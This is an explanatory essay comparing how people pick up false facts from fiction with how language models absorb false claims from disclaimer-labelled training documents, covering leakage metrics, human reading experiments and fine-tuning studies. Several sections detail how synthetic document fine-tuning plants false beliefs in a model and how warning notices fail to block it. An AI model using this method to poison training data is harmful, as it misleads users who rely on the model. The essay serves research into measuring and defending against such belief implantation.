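# Comparing leakage from fiction in people with leakage from framed content in language models

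## What leakage is and how it is measured

Leakage from fiction occurs when a reader picks up a false statement from a story and later gives it as a true answer about the world. Psychologists have documented it in people since at least the early 1990s. Since 2025, AI researchers have described what looks like a similar effect in language models, the programs that underlie chatbots. When they train a model on documents plainly labeled as false, the model often states the content as fact. Whether models do worse than people depends on what one counts and what one subtracts, and also on the scale, since the two can tie on one scale and differ on another.

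### One reader and one model

In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) reported experiments in which people read short stories, waited a little and took a general knowledge test. Some of the stories contained errors. *Facts from Fiction* (Houts, 2021), a master's thesis that reuses the same stories, gives the example of a narrator who recalls sailing across the Atlantic and calls it the largest ocean in the world. The largest is the Pacific, which most readers will have learned at school. A reader who then answers "Atlantic" on the test has carried the error out of the fiction. Marsh and colleagues found that reading an error made such answers more likely, for both obscure and better-known facts, and that repeated reading strengthened the effect.

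In the language-model example from Penman's *Epistemic Goggles* (2026), the planted story is that the singer Ed Sheeran won the men's 100 metres at the 2024 Paris Olympics. About 10,000 machine-written documents elaborate on the story, including forum threads in which users argue over what he spent on a training facility. Each document opens and closes with a strongly worded notice that none of this happened. Penman trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on these documents and others like them, and the resulting models identified the planted content as fictional only about 9% of the time. Penman took the documents and the effect's name, "Negation Neglect", from work by Mayne and colleagues earlier in 2026.

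Three terms apply to both people and models. The planted claim is the false statement that experimenters put into a text. The frame is the signal that marks the claim as something other than plain fact, which is the story form for people and the notices for models. Framed content is any content marked this way, whether as fiction, as false, as a hypothesis or as the word of an unreliable source.

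### How a text gets into a model

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. In training, a program gives the model real text, compares its prediction with the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Developers first train the model on an enormous general collection of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller, chosen set of texts.

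This basic procedure doesn't check whether a text is true. A warning at the top of a document is also just text to predict, and its few lines are followed by several hundred words that treat the claim as true. Penman guesses that this imbalance might be why the frame has so little effect.

Synthetic document fine-tuning uses the procedure to plant a claim on purpose. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) start with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, including background and consequences. One of their claims is that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. A language model then lists kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, proposes particular documents of each kind, writes them and revises them. The researchers mix 40,000 of these documents,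 each about 500 tokens long, with 40,000 ordinary web texts and fine-tune a model on the mixture. They also put a tag at the start of every synthetic document and exclude the tag from the training loss. Without the web texts and the tag, the model brings up the planted claim in unrelated conversations.

Every document in that corpus presents the claim as true. If the experimenter adds a notice to each document that the claim is false, as in the Sheeran test, the corpus becomes framed content.

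In-context reading does not change the model's weights. The experimenter puts a text into the prompt, the input that the model responds to, and asks about it while it is still there. Frames work well under these conditions. Penman notes that models have no trouble with a "don't believe this" marker on a document in their prompt. Slocum and colleagues also tried to plant claims through the prompt alone. They found that telling the model to scrutinise its answers made these claims much less influential, but barely weakened claims planted by fine-tuning.

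Both procedures differ somewhat from the human experiments, in which participants no longer have the story in front of them when they answer questions. In *Reducing reliance on inaccurate information* (Rapp, Hinze and colleagues, 2013), participants spent seven and a half minutes on puzzles after the story, then judged which statements were true "in everyday life". A model with the text in its prompt can still consult it while answering. Fine-tuning is closer to the human experiments in that respect, but it trains the model on thousands of documents, whereas each person read one story.

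### Three conditions

The uptake rate is the share of answers in one condition that agree with the planted claim. A fair comparison of people and models needs this rate from three conditions for each.

In the neutral condition, people or models answer the same questions without having seen the planted claim. The uptake rate in this condition is n. Experimenters can measure it by removing the error from the story. In the neutral version that Houts describes, the narrator sails across the largest ocean in the world without naming it. Experimenters can also use a different story, as Rapp and colleagues did. They first gave students a 19-page story about a kidnapping, with accurate and inaccurate assertions in the dialogue. The students made about twice as many wrong judgments on topics where the story had been inaccurate as on topics where it had been accurate. This gap could have arisen because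 the inaccurate assertions misled students or because the accurate ones helped them, so a second group read an unrelated detective story and answered the same questions.

We can't assume that n is zero, because people guess and already hold some false beliefs. When Rapp and colleagues tested their assertions on students who had read no story, about 92% on average picked the accurate version, but for one assertion only 68% did, and nearly a third picked the false version.

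With models, n can be much larger. Some of the claims that Slocum and colleagues planted concern events after the end of the model's training data. The researchers chose true events that were surprising, so the false version, in which the event never happened, seemed more likely. The model agreed with the false version at a high rate even before fine-tuning. In one of the tests, the unmodified model also refused to answer about half of these questions, compared with a fifth after fine-tuning. The researchers excluded refusals and ambiguous answers when they calculated their rates. If a model answers 50 of 100 questions and agrees with the false version in 30 of them, excluding the refusals raises n from 30% to 60%.

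The framed condition gives the rate f. In this condition, people are tested after reading the story, and models are tested after being exposed to the documents with notices. This condition gets the most public attention.

In the asserted condition, the same content is presented as plain fact, and the uptake rate is a. This is easy to arrange for a model, because the experimenter only has to leave out the notices. In studies of people, it is the condition most likely to be missing. The story experiments include a truthful version, in which the narrator crosses the Pacific, alongside the misleading and neutral ones. The truthful version measures how well people learn a correct answer from fiction, so it does not serve as the asserted condition. It does not measure how many people would have written "Atlantic" after reading the error in a textbook. *Learning misinformation from fictional sources*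 provides the nearest human parallel by comparing errors in stories with the same errors in matched lists. The lists only approximate the asserted condition, because nothing guarantees to participants that sentences in a laboratory list are true.

Penman's experiment has the opposite gap. It compares training on plain documents with training on documents that carry notices, so it bears on a and f, but the results table leaves the unmodified model's resistance scores blank. n would have to be measured even for another of the planted stories, about an invented dentist in Portland whom no model can have heard of. Penman's scoring counts an answer as absorbed if it elaborates on the premise, for instance by making up opening hours for the practice, and a model that had never seen the documents might do that if the question took the dentist's existence for granted. Slocum and colleagues come closer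 to a full set of measurements, with results for the unmodified model, for plain documents, and for documents with a disclaimer at the top.

### Raw and relative leakage

Two measures follow from the three rates:

raw leakage = f − n

relative leakage = (f − n) / (a − n)

Raw leakage is the number of extra false answers per hundred that the framed content produces. Relative leakage is the rise in uptake caused by the framed content, divided by the rise the same content would have caused if presented as plain fact. It ranges from 0, when the frame prevents the entire rise, to 1, when the frame has no effect.

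The numbers below are invented. They do not come from any experiment.

| Invented data | n | f | a | Raw leakage | Relative leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5% | 20% | 25% | 15 points | 15/20 = 0.75 |
| Model | 10% | 70% | 90% | 60 points | 60/80 = 0.75 |

One writer could report from this table that the model leaks four times as much as people do. Another could report that the frame protects both equally little. Both would be right. The two statements fit together because raw leakage is a product:

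f − n = (a − n) × relative leakage

The first factor, a − n, is how readily the reader or model takes up the claim when nothing warns against it. It is 20 points for the invented people and 80 for the invented model, which accounts for the whole fourfold difference between them. That difference would exist even if the experiment had no frame. A model that has gone through thousands of documents on one claim and a person who met the claim once in a subordinate clause will differ on a − n for reasons unrelated to fiction.

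The right measure depends on the question. A developer who wants to know how many wrong answers a product will give because of a labelled set of documents should look at raw leakage. The claim that models, unlike people, ignore the frame is about relative leakage, so even large raw figures cannot support it.

When f equals a, relative leakage is 1 whatever the value of n, as long as a and n differ. In Penman's Sheeran test, the models resisted the claim in 22% of answers both with and without the notices. Resistance is not quite the complement of uptake, because Penman also has a category for incoherent output. But if incoherent output was about equally common in both runs, relative leakage in that test was close to 1, even though the neutral rate is missing. Raw leakage remains unknown without that rate.

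### Where the two measures go wrong

The ratio becomes unreliable when a is close to n, because the denominator is then small and any noise in it moves the result a long way. An approximate standard error for relative leakage, R, is

SE(R) ≈ √[Var(f) + R² Var(a) + (1 − R)² Var(n)] / (a − n)

If each rate in the invented example is based on 200 independent answers, the 95% interval for the ratio is about 0.66 to 0.84 for the model and 0.39 to 1.11 for people. Both ratios are 0.75, but the model's is measured fairly well and indicates a weak frame, while the human data are consistent with anything from a frame that blocks most of the effect to one that blocks none of it. Real answers are clustered, with several from each person and several to each question, so intervals that account for this would usually be wider. If asserted content had raised the human rate only to 8%, a change of one percentage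 point in f would shift the ratio by a third. If a falls below n, which can happen by chance, the ratio can't be sensibly interpreted.

This is a practical worry for plausible claims like those for which Slocum and colleagues' unmodified model already favored the falsehood. For such claims, n and a are close together, so a relative figure would be mostly noise.

The other problem is that percentages are bounded at 0 and 100. If n is 60%, raw leakage cannot exceed 40 points, however gullible the reader is. Heavy training can also push f and a so close to 100% that relative leakage hides the frame's remaining effect. Suppose the invented model is trained longer, until a is 99% and f is 97%, with n still at 10%. Relative leakage is then 0.98, which suggests that the frame does almost nothing. Yet the odds of a false answer are 99 to 1 without the frame and about 32 to 1 with it, so the frame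 still cuts them to about a third.

### The log-odds version

A standard remedy is to replace each rate p by its log-odds, also called the logit:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The log-odds scale has no upper or lower limit. Log-odds leakage is logit(f) − logit(n), and the relative version divides that difference by logit(a) − logit(n). Rapp and colleagues check their comparison of error percentages with a generalized linear mixed model, which belongs to a family of methods that includes regression on log-odds.

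The invented data give different results on the log-odds scale. Log-odds leakage is 1.56 for people and 3.04 for the model, so the model leaks about twice as much as people, compared with four times as much in the raw figures. Relative leakage, which was tied on the raw scale, is now 0.84 for people and 0.69 for the model. This is because the frame reduces the odds of a false answer by a larger factor in the model. It lowers them from 1/3 to 1/4 in people, a factor of 1.33, and from 9 to about 2.3 in the model, a factor of nearly 3.9.

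The data alone cannot determine which scale is right. Log-odds make sense if each encounter with a claim is thought to add a roughly constant push towards it, so that moving from 90% to 99% takes considerable further exposure. They are much less useful for estimating how many users will get a wrong answer, because a rise from 0.1% to 1% is as large in log-odds as a rise from 50% to 91%, and few people would call those equally serious.

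Log-odds are also undefined at exactly 0% or 100%. Small experiments often produce such rates, and so do strong effects. When the documents carried notices, for example, Penman's models resisted the claim about the invented dentist in 0% of answers. The usual correction adds half an answer to each count before dividing, but with few answers the result then depends heavily on the correction. The ratio also remains unreliable on the log-odds scale when a is close to n. The sensible practice is to publish n, f and a, with the number of answers behind each, so that readers can compute whichever version they need.

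### Rejected or forgotten

The measures described so far cannot be used to distinguish readers who recognize a story's claims as fiction from readers who don't remember them. One reader might remember the sentence about the Atlantic, know that it came from a story and write "Pacific". Another might skim the page, take in nothing about oceans and also write "Pacific". Both count as zero leakage, but only the first reader set the claim aside because it was fictional. If people forget most of what a story mentions in passing, their low leakage may be due more to poor memory than to the ability to separate fiction from fact.

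The memory-restricted version deals with this by counting only the planted claims that the reader can still report. It is the uptake rate for those claims minus the neutral rate for the same claims. A relative figure requires restricting the asserted condition in the same way.

In the invented example, counting only remembered claims could shrink the gap between people and the model from 45 points to about 28. Suppose people remember 40 of every 100 planted claims and give the false answer on 16 of those, plus 4 of the 60 they have forgotten, for an overall rate of 20%. Their rate among remembered claims is 40%, so if n is 5% there too, their restricted leakage is 35 points, compared with 15 overall. Suppose the model retains 95 of 100 claims and gives the false answer on 69 of those, plus one of the other five. Its restricted leakage is about 63 points, compared with 60 overall.

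Experimenters can collect the data this needs. In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), Marsh and Fazio tested ways of making readers less suggestible, and in one experiment they asked readers about errors after every sentence. According to a summary by Dreyer (2013), readers still repeated on the test about 5% of the errors they had acknowledged while reading. This applies the restricted idea in its strictest form, because it tracks the specific claims each reader noticed and rejected. But 5% is an uptake rate, and the summary gives no neutral rate for the same questions. If people who never saw those errors would also have produced them 5% of the time, the leakage from rejected claims was zero.

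In people, remembering something and accepting it as true do not always go together. *Debriefing works*, a study of people who had read fabricated news stories, measured the two separately. At follow-up, participants rated the fabricated stories from the first session as less truthful than fabricated stories that were new to them (means of 18.88 and 22.06), even though the familiar stories had produced more false memories. Some of those memories may have been of events that participants no longer believed in, and others may have been memories of the first session that participants no longer recognized as coming from it.

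That second possibility complicates the memory question. Marsh and colleagues found that readers knew they were drawing on the stories, but that reading a fact in a story also made them more likely to think they had known it beforehand. This happened even with false claims that hardly anyone produced without reading the story. So a reader may recall a claim perfectly but be wrong about where it came from. It is better to ask "did the story mention this?" than "where did you learn this?", and to ask it after the quiz, so that the reminder cannot change the answers.

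The restricted rate is also subject to selection bias, because the claims people remember are not a random sample of the claims they read. People may remember an error because it surprised them, which would make the rate look low. They may also recall a claim more easily if it struck them as true, which would make the rate look high. The restricted rate therefore describes what happens to remembered claims, but it is not a clean estimate of the frame's effect on them.

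Invented subjects make it easier to test whether a model has retained the documents' frame. A model may deny that Sheeran won a gold medal simply because it learned in its original training that he is a singer. But if it repeats the documents' details about a non-existent person or material and labels them fictional, it must have retained both the content and the frame. A flat statement that no such dentist exists is weaker evidence, because a model that had learned nothing from the documents could produce it too.

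Asking the model outright is a poor substitute. Slocum and colleagues told their fine-tuned models that they had recently learned something false and asked what it was, then repeated the test with the word "true". The models named the planted claim about equally often in both cases. This suggests that they named it because training had made it prominent, so their answers are little evidence of whether they had recorded it as true or false. Models trained with the tag and the added web text almost lost the ability to name the claim when asked this way, although they still gave answers that agreed with it. A memory test for a model therefore has to mention the subject and ask what the model can report about it, just as people are asked whether the story said anything about oceans.

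## How much false information people take from stories

Much of the human evidence comes from experiments in which people read a story and then take a quiz. They repeat errors from the story even on subjects they know well, and general warnings do little to stop them. The rate of leakage varies with readers' age and with how closely they check each sentence.

### The standard experiment

The experimenter picks facts that could plausibly come up in a short story and writes a correct, a misleading and a neutral reference to each, as in the ocean example. Participants read a series of stories that mix the three. Different readers should see different versions of the same fact, because otherwise a gap between answers after misleading and neutral references could arise only because one set of questions was harder.

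After a short delay, everyone takes a general knowledge test. Participants produce the answers themselves, so someone who doesn't know the largest ocean can guess or leave the question blank. Raw leakage is how much more often participants give the story's error after the misleading version than after the neutral one.

Misleading stories do more than add wrong answers. They also push the number of correct answers below the level in the neutral condition. Every response is either correct, or the story's error, or something else (another wrong answer or a blank), and the three shares add up to 100%. It follows that

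f − n = (fall in correct answers) + (fall in other responses)

In an invented example, 60% of responses after neutral stories are correct, 5% match the error in the misleading version, and 35% are blanks or other mistakes. After misleading stories, the shares are 52%, 20% and 28%. Raw leakage is the rise in responses that match the error, here 15 points. This rise corresponds to a net fall of 8 points in correct answers and 7 points in blanks and other mistakes. Someone who had no answer and picked one up from a novel has made a fairly ordinary mistake. The loss of correct answers is more surprising, and a single uptake rate doesn't show it separately.

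In the three experiments that Marsh and colleagues reported in 2003, errors about obscure facts probably filled a gap in most readers' knowledge, while errors about better-known facts more often replaced the right answer. For the errors that hardly anyone made without the story, n is close to zero, so guessing explains very little of f.

But some people don't know even well-known facts, so the few participants who write "Atlantic" may never have learned that the answer is "Pacific". The experimenter has to know what each participant knew before reading the story to find out whether stories override knowledge.

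### Errors about things people know

In *Creating illusions of knowledge*, Fazio, Barber and colleagues (2013) asked participants general knowledge questions two weeks before having them read stories that contained errors, such as the claim that Franklin invented the light bulb. On a later test, participants repeated story errors on questions they had previously answered correctly, even those they had answered with the highest level of confidence.

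The confidence result matters because a correct answer on a single test can be a lucky guess, in which case the person had no knowledge for the story to override. Lucky guesses should be rare among the answers people are most confident about.

Fazio and colleagues also found that the misinformation effect, the increase in errors due to the story, was equivalent for facts that participants had known and facts that they had not. They conclude that prior knowledge offered no protection. However, the final error rates could still differ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the story raises the error rate from 1% to 11% for known facts and from 5% to 15% for unknown ones. Both increases are 10 points, but people still make fewer errors about the facts they knew. Measured in odds, the story has a much larger effect on the known facts, multiplying the odds of the false answer by about 12, compared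 with about 3.4 for the unknown ones.

A participant who writes "Franklin" may still remember Edison but find the story's name easier to retrieve because they saw it more recently. A single test can't distinguish this from the story having replaced the participant's earlier belief, and the answer counts as leakage either way.

### Warnings and checking

Readers who know the right answer could in principle catch a story's errors as they read. In *Learning errors from fiction*, Marsh and Fazio tried three ways to get them to do so.

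Marsh and Fazio first warned students that the stories contained errors and, according to Dreyer, varied when the warning came. The students relied on the stories as much as before. Following the story may have taken up the attention needed for checking, so in their next experiment Marsh and Fazio warned everyone and wrote the stories at either a 6th-grade or a 12th-grade reading level (roughly ages 11 and 17 in American schools). The easier stories left readers more capacity for checking, but those readers were no less suggestible. Extra time doesn't seem to help either. When experimenters presented such stories more slowly, participants later repeated more of the errors.

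In the last experiment, participants pressed a key each time they detected an error, which reduced the number of errors they repeated on the test but didn't eliminate them. Marsh and Fazio conclude that readers don't spontaneously monitor fiction for accuracy but can do it if something keeps reminding them.

The errors that survive checking are a mixture of ones that readers noticed and ones that they missed. If d is the share they notice, then

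f = d × (uptake of noticed errors) + (1 − d) × (uptake of missed errors)

Dreyer reports that readers repeat 5% of the errors they notice. If, for illustration, readers noticed half of the errors and repeated 25% of those they missed, the overall rate would be 15%, with 12.5 of those points coming from missed errors. If they noticed 80% instead, the overall rate would fall to 9%. With numbers like these, readers' failure to notice errors matters much more than what they do with the ones they notice.

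Readers can't notice that "Atlantic" is wrong without some idea of the right answer, so checking can only help with facts they know something about. This also helps explain the result from Fazio and colleagues. Knowledge seems to protect readers mainly when they use it to check the text rather than just following the plot.

Pointing out what to check can backfire. Eslick, Fazio and Marsh (2011), in *Ironic effects of drawing attention to story errors*, highlighted the information that readers were supposed to evaluate so that they didn't have to find it themselves. Highlighting errors made readers more suggestible later. Eslick and colleagues conclude that readers can identify the information that needs evaluating, and that they go wrong because they fail to monitor for errors. The highlighting may have made the errors easier to remember without making readers judge them, but this is only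 a guess.

These results make Penman's finding about notices seem a little less strange, since people also get little benefit from a warning at the start of a text. But Penman's notices identify the planted story as false, while readers given a general warning about errors still have to work out which sentences are wrong.

### Conclusions that readers draw themselves

A story can also teach people something false that it never states. Butler, Dennis and Marsh (2012), in *Inferring facts from fiction*, wrote stories in which readers had to combine two references to infer a fact about the world. To make up an example, a captain announces that the ship has entered the largest ocean on Earth, and a sailor later writes home from the Atlantic. Together, these sentences imply that the Atlantic is the largest ocean, though neither states it.

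Participants drew such conclusions and used them on the later test, whether the conclusions were true or false. It made no difference whether the two references were in consecutive sentences or many sentences apart.

This makes it unlikely that people who repeat story errors are only echoing a phrase they just read. It also means an experiment that scores only explicit errors will undercount the false answers a story causes.

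### Age and memory

Studies of different age groups suggest that people with poorer memories take less false information from stories, although one might expect them to take more because they would be worse at keeping fiction and fact apart.

In 2005 Marsh and colleagues compared younger adults, healthy older adults and people with very mild or mild dementia of the Alzheimer type, who all listened to and read stories containing correct and incorrect facts. Correct references to relatively well-known facts helped every group on a later test. The healthy older adults also picked up errors, but fewer than the younger adults did. The stories influenced people with dementia less, and their effect on this group was greatest when the situation reminded people that the stories might hold the answers.

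Marsh and colleagues explain this with two kinds of memory. A correct statement in a story activates general knowledge the reader already has, which still works when memory for recent events is poor. A false statement has less existing knowledge to activate, so repeating it depends more on remembering the story.

*Older, not younger, children learn more false facts from stories* (Fazio and Marsh, 2008) found a similar pattern in children in the early school years. Children of all ages answered more questions correctly after hearing the correct fact in a story, but only the older ones repeated errors from the stories. The older children were also better at remembering where they had heard something, so confusion about sources can't explain why they were more suggestible. Fazio and Marsh attribute the difference to the older children's better memory for the false statements.

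The younger children apparently leaked little because they forgot the information, not because they judged it well. The choice of participants therefore affects the human baseline. Students, who took part in several of these experiments, are probably at an age when leakage is relatively high. A model that leaks about as much as students do would look worse if compared with pensioners.

The reminder effect in people with dementia also raises the possibility that participants treat the quiz as a test on the stories and answer from them without believing what they write. The 2003 participants knew they were using the stories, which fits this interpretation. But their belief that they had known the errors all along also increased, and a participant who was merely playing along would have no reason to believe that. Quiz answers probably reflect both false beliefs and playing along, so the raw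 figure may overstate how many false beliefs people take away.

### Belief ratings and reaction times

Other studies ask people directly whether statements are true instead of giving them a quiz. In *The Representation of Fictional Information* (1991), Gerrig and Prentice used stories whose characters discuss real-world topics, such as whether most forms of mental illness are contagious and whether brushing is good for the gums. Half of the characters' claims were true and half were false. Readers then took longer to judge statements on these topics when the story had given the false version.

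Gerrig and Prentice took their first experiment as evidence that fictional information enters people's real-world beliefs. In their second, they found signs that readers also store it separately. They suggested that readers form "hybrid representations", which are partly integrated with general knowledge and partly tied to the story.

Reaction times can reveal an influence that answers don't show, because a reader may hesitate over a statement and still judge it correctly. But a delay can't be converted into an uptake rate, because it could mean either that the false claim had some influence on the reader's beliefs or that the reader remembered the claim, remembered that it came from a story, and needed a moment to set it aside, as a reader who respects the frame should.

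Later experiments used agreement ratings. Prentice, Gerrig and Bailis (1997) gave students stories containing weak, unsupported assertions, set at their own school or another one. The students moved towards accepting the assertions, including blatantly false ones, but only when the story took place at the other school. In *Fictional narratives change beliefs* (1999), Wheeler, Green and Brock reported three exact replications. They consistently found the shift towards the assertions but could not reproduce the difference between the schools. To look for an explanation, they also measured how closely readers had scrutinised the stories and their need for cognition (roughly, how much someone enjoys effortful thinking).

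The difference between schools had suggested that readers are more wary when a story's setting is familiar. Without that difference, the rating studies fit better with the quiz results, in which readers made errors even on facts they knew. The fit is still loose, because being familiar with a campus differs from knowing who invented the light bulb.

Ratings are also hard to convert into uptake rates. If every reader starts at 2 on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement, a story can raise the average rating of a false claim by one point either by moving everyone to 3 or by moving a quarter of readers to 6 and leaving the rest at 2. Nobody agrees with the claim in the first case, while 25% do in the second. Studies that report average ratings would need to give the full distribution before anyone could compare their results with a model's answers.

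### The human results side by side

None of these experiments included an asserted condition, so we can't calculate relative leakage from them. The table gives only the direction of raw leakage, which is enough to show that people regularly take errors from fiction. Determining whether a model takes more would require percentages for n and f from comparable questions.

| Study | Outcome | Raw leakage | Missing for relative leakage |
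|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh and colleagues, 2003 | Quiz answers | Above zero for obscure and better-known facts; n very low for some errors | Asserted condition |
| *Learning errors from fiction*, warnings and easier texts | Quiz answers | Above zero; neither measure reduced it | Asserted condition |
| *Learning errors from fiction*, checking while reading | Quiz answers | Smaller but above zero; f is 5% for errors readers had noticed | Asserted condition |
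| Fazio and colleagues | Quiz answers | Above zero; equivalent for known and unknown facts | Asserted condition |
| Butler and colleagues | Quiz answers that require an inference | Above zero | Asserted condition |
| Marsh and colleagues, 2005 | Quiz answers | Smaller in healthy older adults than in younger ones; weaker story effects in dementia | Asserted condition |
| Fazio and Marsh | Quiz answers | Above zero only in the older children | Asserted condition |
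| Gerrig and Prentice | Time taken to judge statements | Slower judgments after false versions; no uptake rate | Asserted condition and uptake rates |
| *Fictional narratives change beliefs* | Agreement ratings | Ratings moved towards the assertions; no uptake rate | Asserted condition and uptake rates |

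## How much marked content models absorb in training

The story experiments had no condition that presented the same content as fact, but two studies of language models did. Slocum and colleagues (2025) and Penman (2026) each trained models on versions of the same documents with and without notices. The notices usually made little difference in both studies, although the results are harder to reconcile for the most absurd claims.

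### From one claim to 40,000 documents

Slocum and colleagues planted 24 false claims, normally one per model, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights. Their procedure starts with a description of a world in which the claim is true. One claim was that stock-market traders unconsciously place orders at prices that follow Fibonacci ratios. Its description names the researcher who supposedly discovered this, cites an analysis of 14 million trades and adds a brain-imaging study to explain the mechanism. Such detail makes a claim more believable and helps keep the training documents consistent. If the claim were that gravity weakened with the cube of distance, for example, the documents would need to agree on whether a year still had its usual length.

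The 40,000 documents for one claim total about 20 million tokens and cost roughly $80 to generate. The researchers used them to train an adapter, a comparatively small set of weights added to the model's original ones, which stay fixed.

The researchers sorted the claims by how hard they expected each one would be to plant. The easiest claims concern events after the model's training data ends. Others contradict that data without being absurd, such as a report that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022. "Subtle" claims are technical falsehoods, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. "Egregious" claims conflict with basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

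When the documents simply presented the claim as true, the procedure worked well for everything except some of the egregious claims. Models applied the claim in tasks that never mentioned it, such as writing software for an oven, and most kept defending it through four rounds of argument with another model. Results were less consistent for the egregious claims. For example, a model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could also identify it as the error in a text when asked to find one.

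### Adding notices to the documents

Slocum and colleagues then put notices at the top of every document. The short version stated that the document was synthetic and that someone had inserted it into training data to make models believe something false. The longer one also summarized the false world and identified which parts of it were false. A third, more conspicuous notice called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan".

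The notices lowered uptake for egregious claims. They had little or no effect on the other groups, where neither the extra detail nor the silly country name helped. The pattern was the same when the researchers replaced the documents with invented conversations between a user and an assistant, whether the notice came at the start of the user's message or the assistant's reply.

The best evidence comes from the subtle claims and the claims about earlier events, because n was already high for claims about events after the training data. If the notices left f close to a for the subtle and earlier-event claims, relative leakage was close to 1.

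Egregious claims may be an exception because the model has already learned much that contradicts them. A notice that gravity does not follow an inverse cube law is consistent with that knowledge, while the model has learned little that would support a notice about Roman concrete. But the plain documents also worked less well for egregious claims, so the notices may have needed only a small effect to keep the model from believing them.

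The notices' weak effect elsewhere can't be because models fail to understand them. When the researchers asked models whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily found the notices and recognized the content as false. The original Llama model also rated many documents without notices as obviously machine-made, often nearly as strongly as those with notices, yet the model still learned the claims when trained on them. Slocum and colleagues leave open whether the model doesn't make this judgment during training or makes it and learns the content anyway.

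They also varied how reliable the documents seemed, without labelling them false. One version attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, another to believable invented ones, and another to nobody. The attribution made no difference to uptake. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered uptake on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so it is unclear whether lost authority caused the drop.

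Another experiment used training similar to the general warnings that Marsh and Fazio gave their readers. Before planting claims, the researchers trained the model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post that fully explains how people use synthetic document fine-tuning to plant false beliefs. The model absorbed the claims as readily as before.

### The same documents with and without notices

Penman used a much smaller model, with 8 billion weights. A judge model sorted the answers into four classes:

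- Absorbed: the answer states the claim or builds on it.
- Resisted: the answer is coherent and treats the content as false.
- Resisted with source: the answer also says where the content came from. This applied only to runs whose frame named a source.
- Incoherent: the answer is degenerate text.

The four tests were Sheeran, Dentist, "Novelists" and "Mixed". The Sheeran and Dentist tests mixed the documents from Mayne and colleagues with an equal amount of ordinary text. "Novelists" covered 24 invented writers, and "Mixed" covered 50 invented things, each from a different field. For "Novelists" and "Mixed", Penman wrote new material and trained a separate adapter for each subject on only one paragraph and five paraphrases of it.

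| Test | Resisted after plain documents | Resisted after documents with notices |
|---|---|---|
| Sheeran | 0.22 ± 0.07 | 0.22 ± 0.03 |
| Dentist | 0.30 ± 0.20 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Novelists | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.01 ± 0.01 |
| Mixed | 0.07 ± 0.02 | 0.12 ± 0.02 |

The margins are 95% intervals across runs that shuffled the documents differently, so they don't show how much the results would vary with other claims or other models.

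The right-hand column averages about 9%, the figure Penman gives in the abstract, and the left-hand column averages 15%. On this measure the models did slightly worse with notices than without them, entirely because of the dentist comparison. That comparison is also the noisiest, with an interval of 10% to 50% for the plain documents, and is too noisy to show that notices backfire. Notices helped only in the Mixed test, where the gain was 5 points, or somewhere between 2 and 8 if we treat the two sets of runs as independent.

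The Novelists result is striking because six short texts about a writer were enough to bring resistance down to 1%, whereas Slocum and colleagues typically needed thousands of documents. But Penman trained these adapters at ten times the learning rate of the longer runs, so each step changed the weights much more. The model also had no earlier knowledge of the novelists that could conflict with the texts.

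The Sheeran result fits poorly with the earlier finding about egregious claims. Most people would find it absurd that a pop star won an Olympic sprint, yet the notices didn't lower uptake at all. Perhaps the claim conflicted less with what this model had learned. Rejecting it firmly requires knowledge of who won in 2024 or of how unlikely a singer is to run that fast, and a model of this size may have learned such things only weakly. If so, whether a claim is egregious depends on the model. The two studies also differ in their documents, notices and scoring, so a single test can't show which difference mattered.

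### What the missing neutral rate does to the estimate

Calculating relative leakage from these figures requires assumptions about the incoherent answers, which also count as not resisted, and about the neutral rates, which are missing for all four tests.

Suppose there were no incoherent answers. Relative leakage is then 1 for the novelists, as it is for Sheeran. The result for the Mixed test depends more on n. With f at 88% and a at 93%, relative leakage would be 0.95 if n were zero, 0.88 if n were 50% and 0.62 if n were 80%. A high n is plausible for invented subjects, since a model may play along with questions that assume they exist. For the dentist, relative leakage is above 1 for any n below 70%, because uptake is higher with the frame than without it.

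If 5% of the answers after marked Sheeran documents were incoherent and none of those after plain documents were, f would fall from 78% to 73%. With n at zero, relative leakage would then be 0.94, so the frame would still be weak.

Raw leakage is harder to estimate, but there is some indirect evidence about n for the two long tests. Penman questioned the models every five steps and describes both groups as starting near the original model's neutral handling and moving towards belief during training. Some of the final uptake must therefore come from the documents.

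### Getting the frame into the weights

Penman shows that a model can store a claim together with the information that it is fictional, even in a small adapter, so an inability to do this doesn't explain these results.

The first method is in-context distillation, which relies on models respecting a frame when it is in their prompt. A "teacher" copy of the model gets the content along with a statement that it is fictional, and answers questions about it. The "student" trains on the plain documents while also learning to match the teacher's answers. In the main table, students resisted the claim in 95% of answers about Sheeran and in all answers about the dentist. This teaching is fairly direct, since the student practises questions on the same subject as the test, though not the test questions themselves. The method also needs new questions and teacher answers for every subject.

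The second method, which gives *Epistemic Goggles* its name, alters the learning process itself. For each batch of text, training calculates a gradient, which indicates how to change every weight so that the text becomes more probable. Penman built a module that reads the signals passing through the adapter and adds a correction to the gradient. If g is the ordinary gradient and r is the correction, the two procedures are

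ordinary training: new weights = old weights + step(g)

training through the module: new weights = old weights + step(g + r)

where "step" is the standard rule that turns a gradient into a change of weights.

The module has to learn which corrections turn "this is true" into "this is fiction". To train it, Penman repeatedly trained adapters through it on plain documents and compared the results with a teacher who had been told the frame. The quantity to minimise was

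(gap from the teacher on questions about the claim) + (gap from the original model on unrelated questions)

The second term keeps the module from damaging what else the model has learned. This stage used about 4,000 invented subjects and took roughly 190 hours of computing time on high-end graphics processors. The module then stayed fixed, and Penman applied it to subjects not used in its training.

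Models trained through the fiction-frame module resisted claims about Sheeran in 94% of answers, about the dentist in 76%, about the novelists in 89% and about the Mixed subjects in 94%. With a second module, whose frame attributed the documents to a safety test by the research group Redwood Research, the rates rose to 99%, 90%, 93% and 98%. The fiction frame alone averages 88%, and the abstract's figure of roughly 91% is close to the average over both modules.

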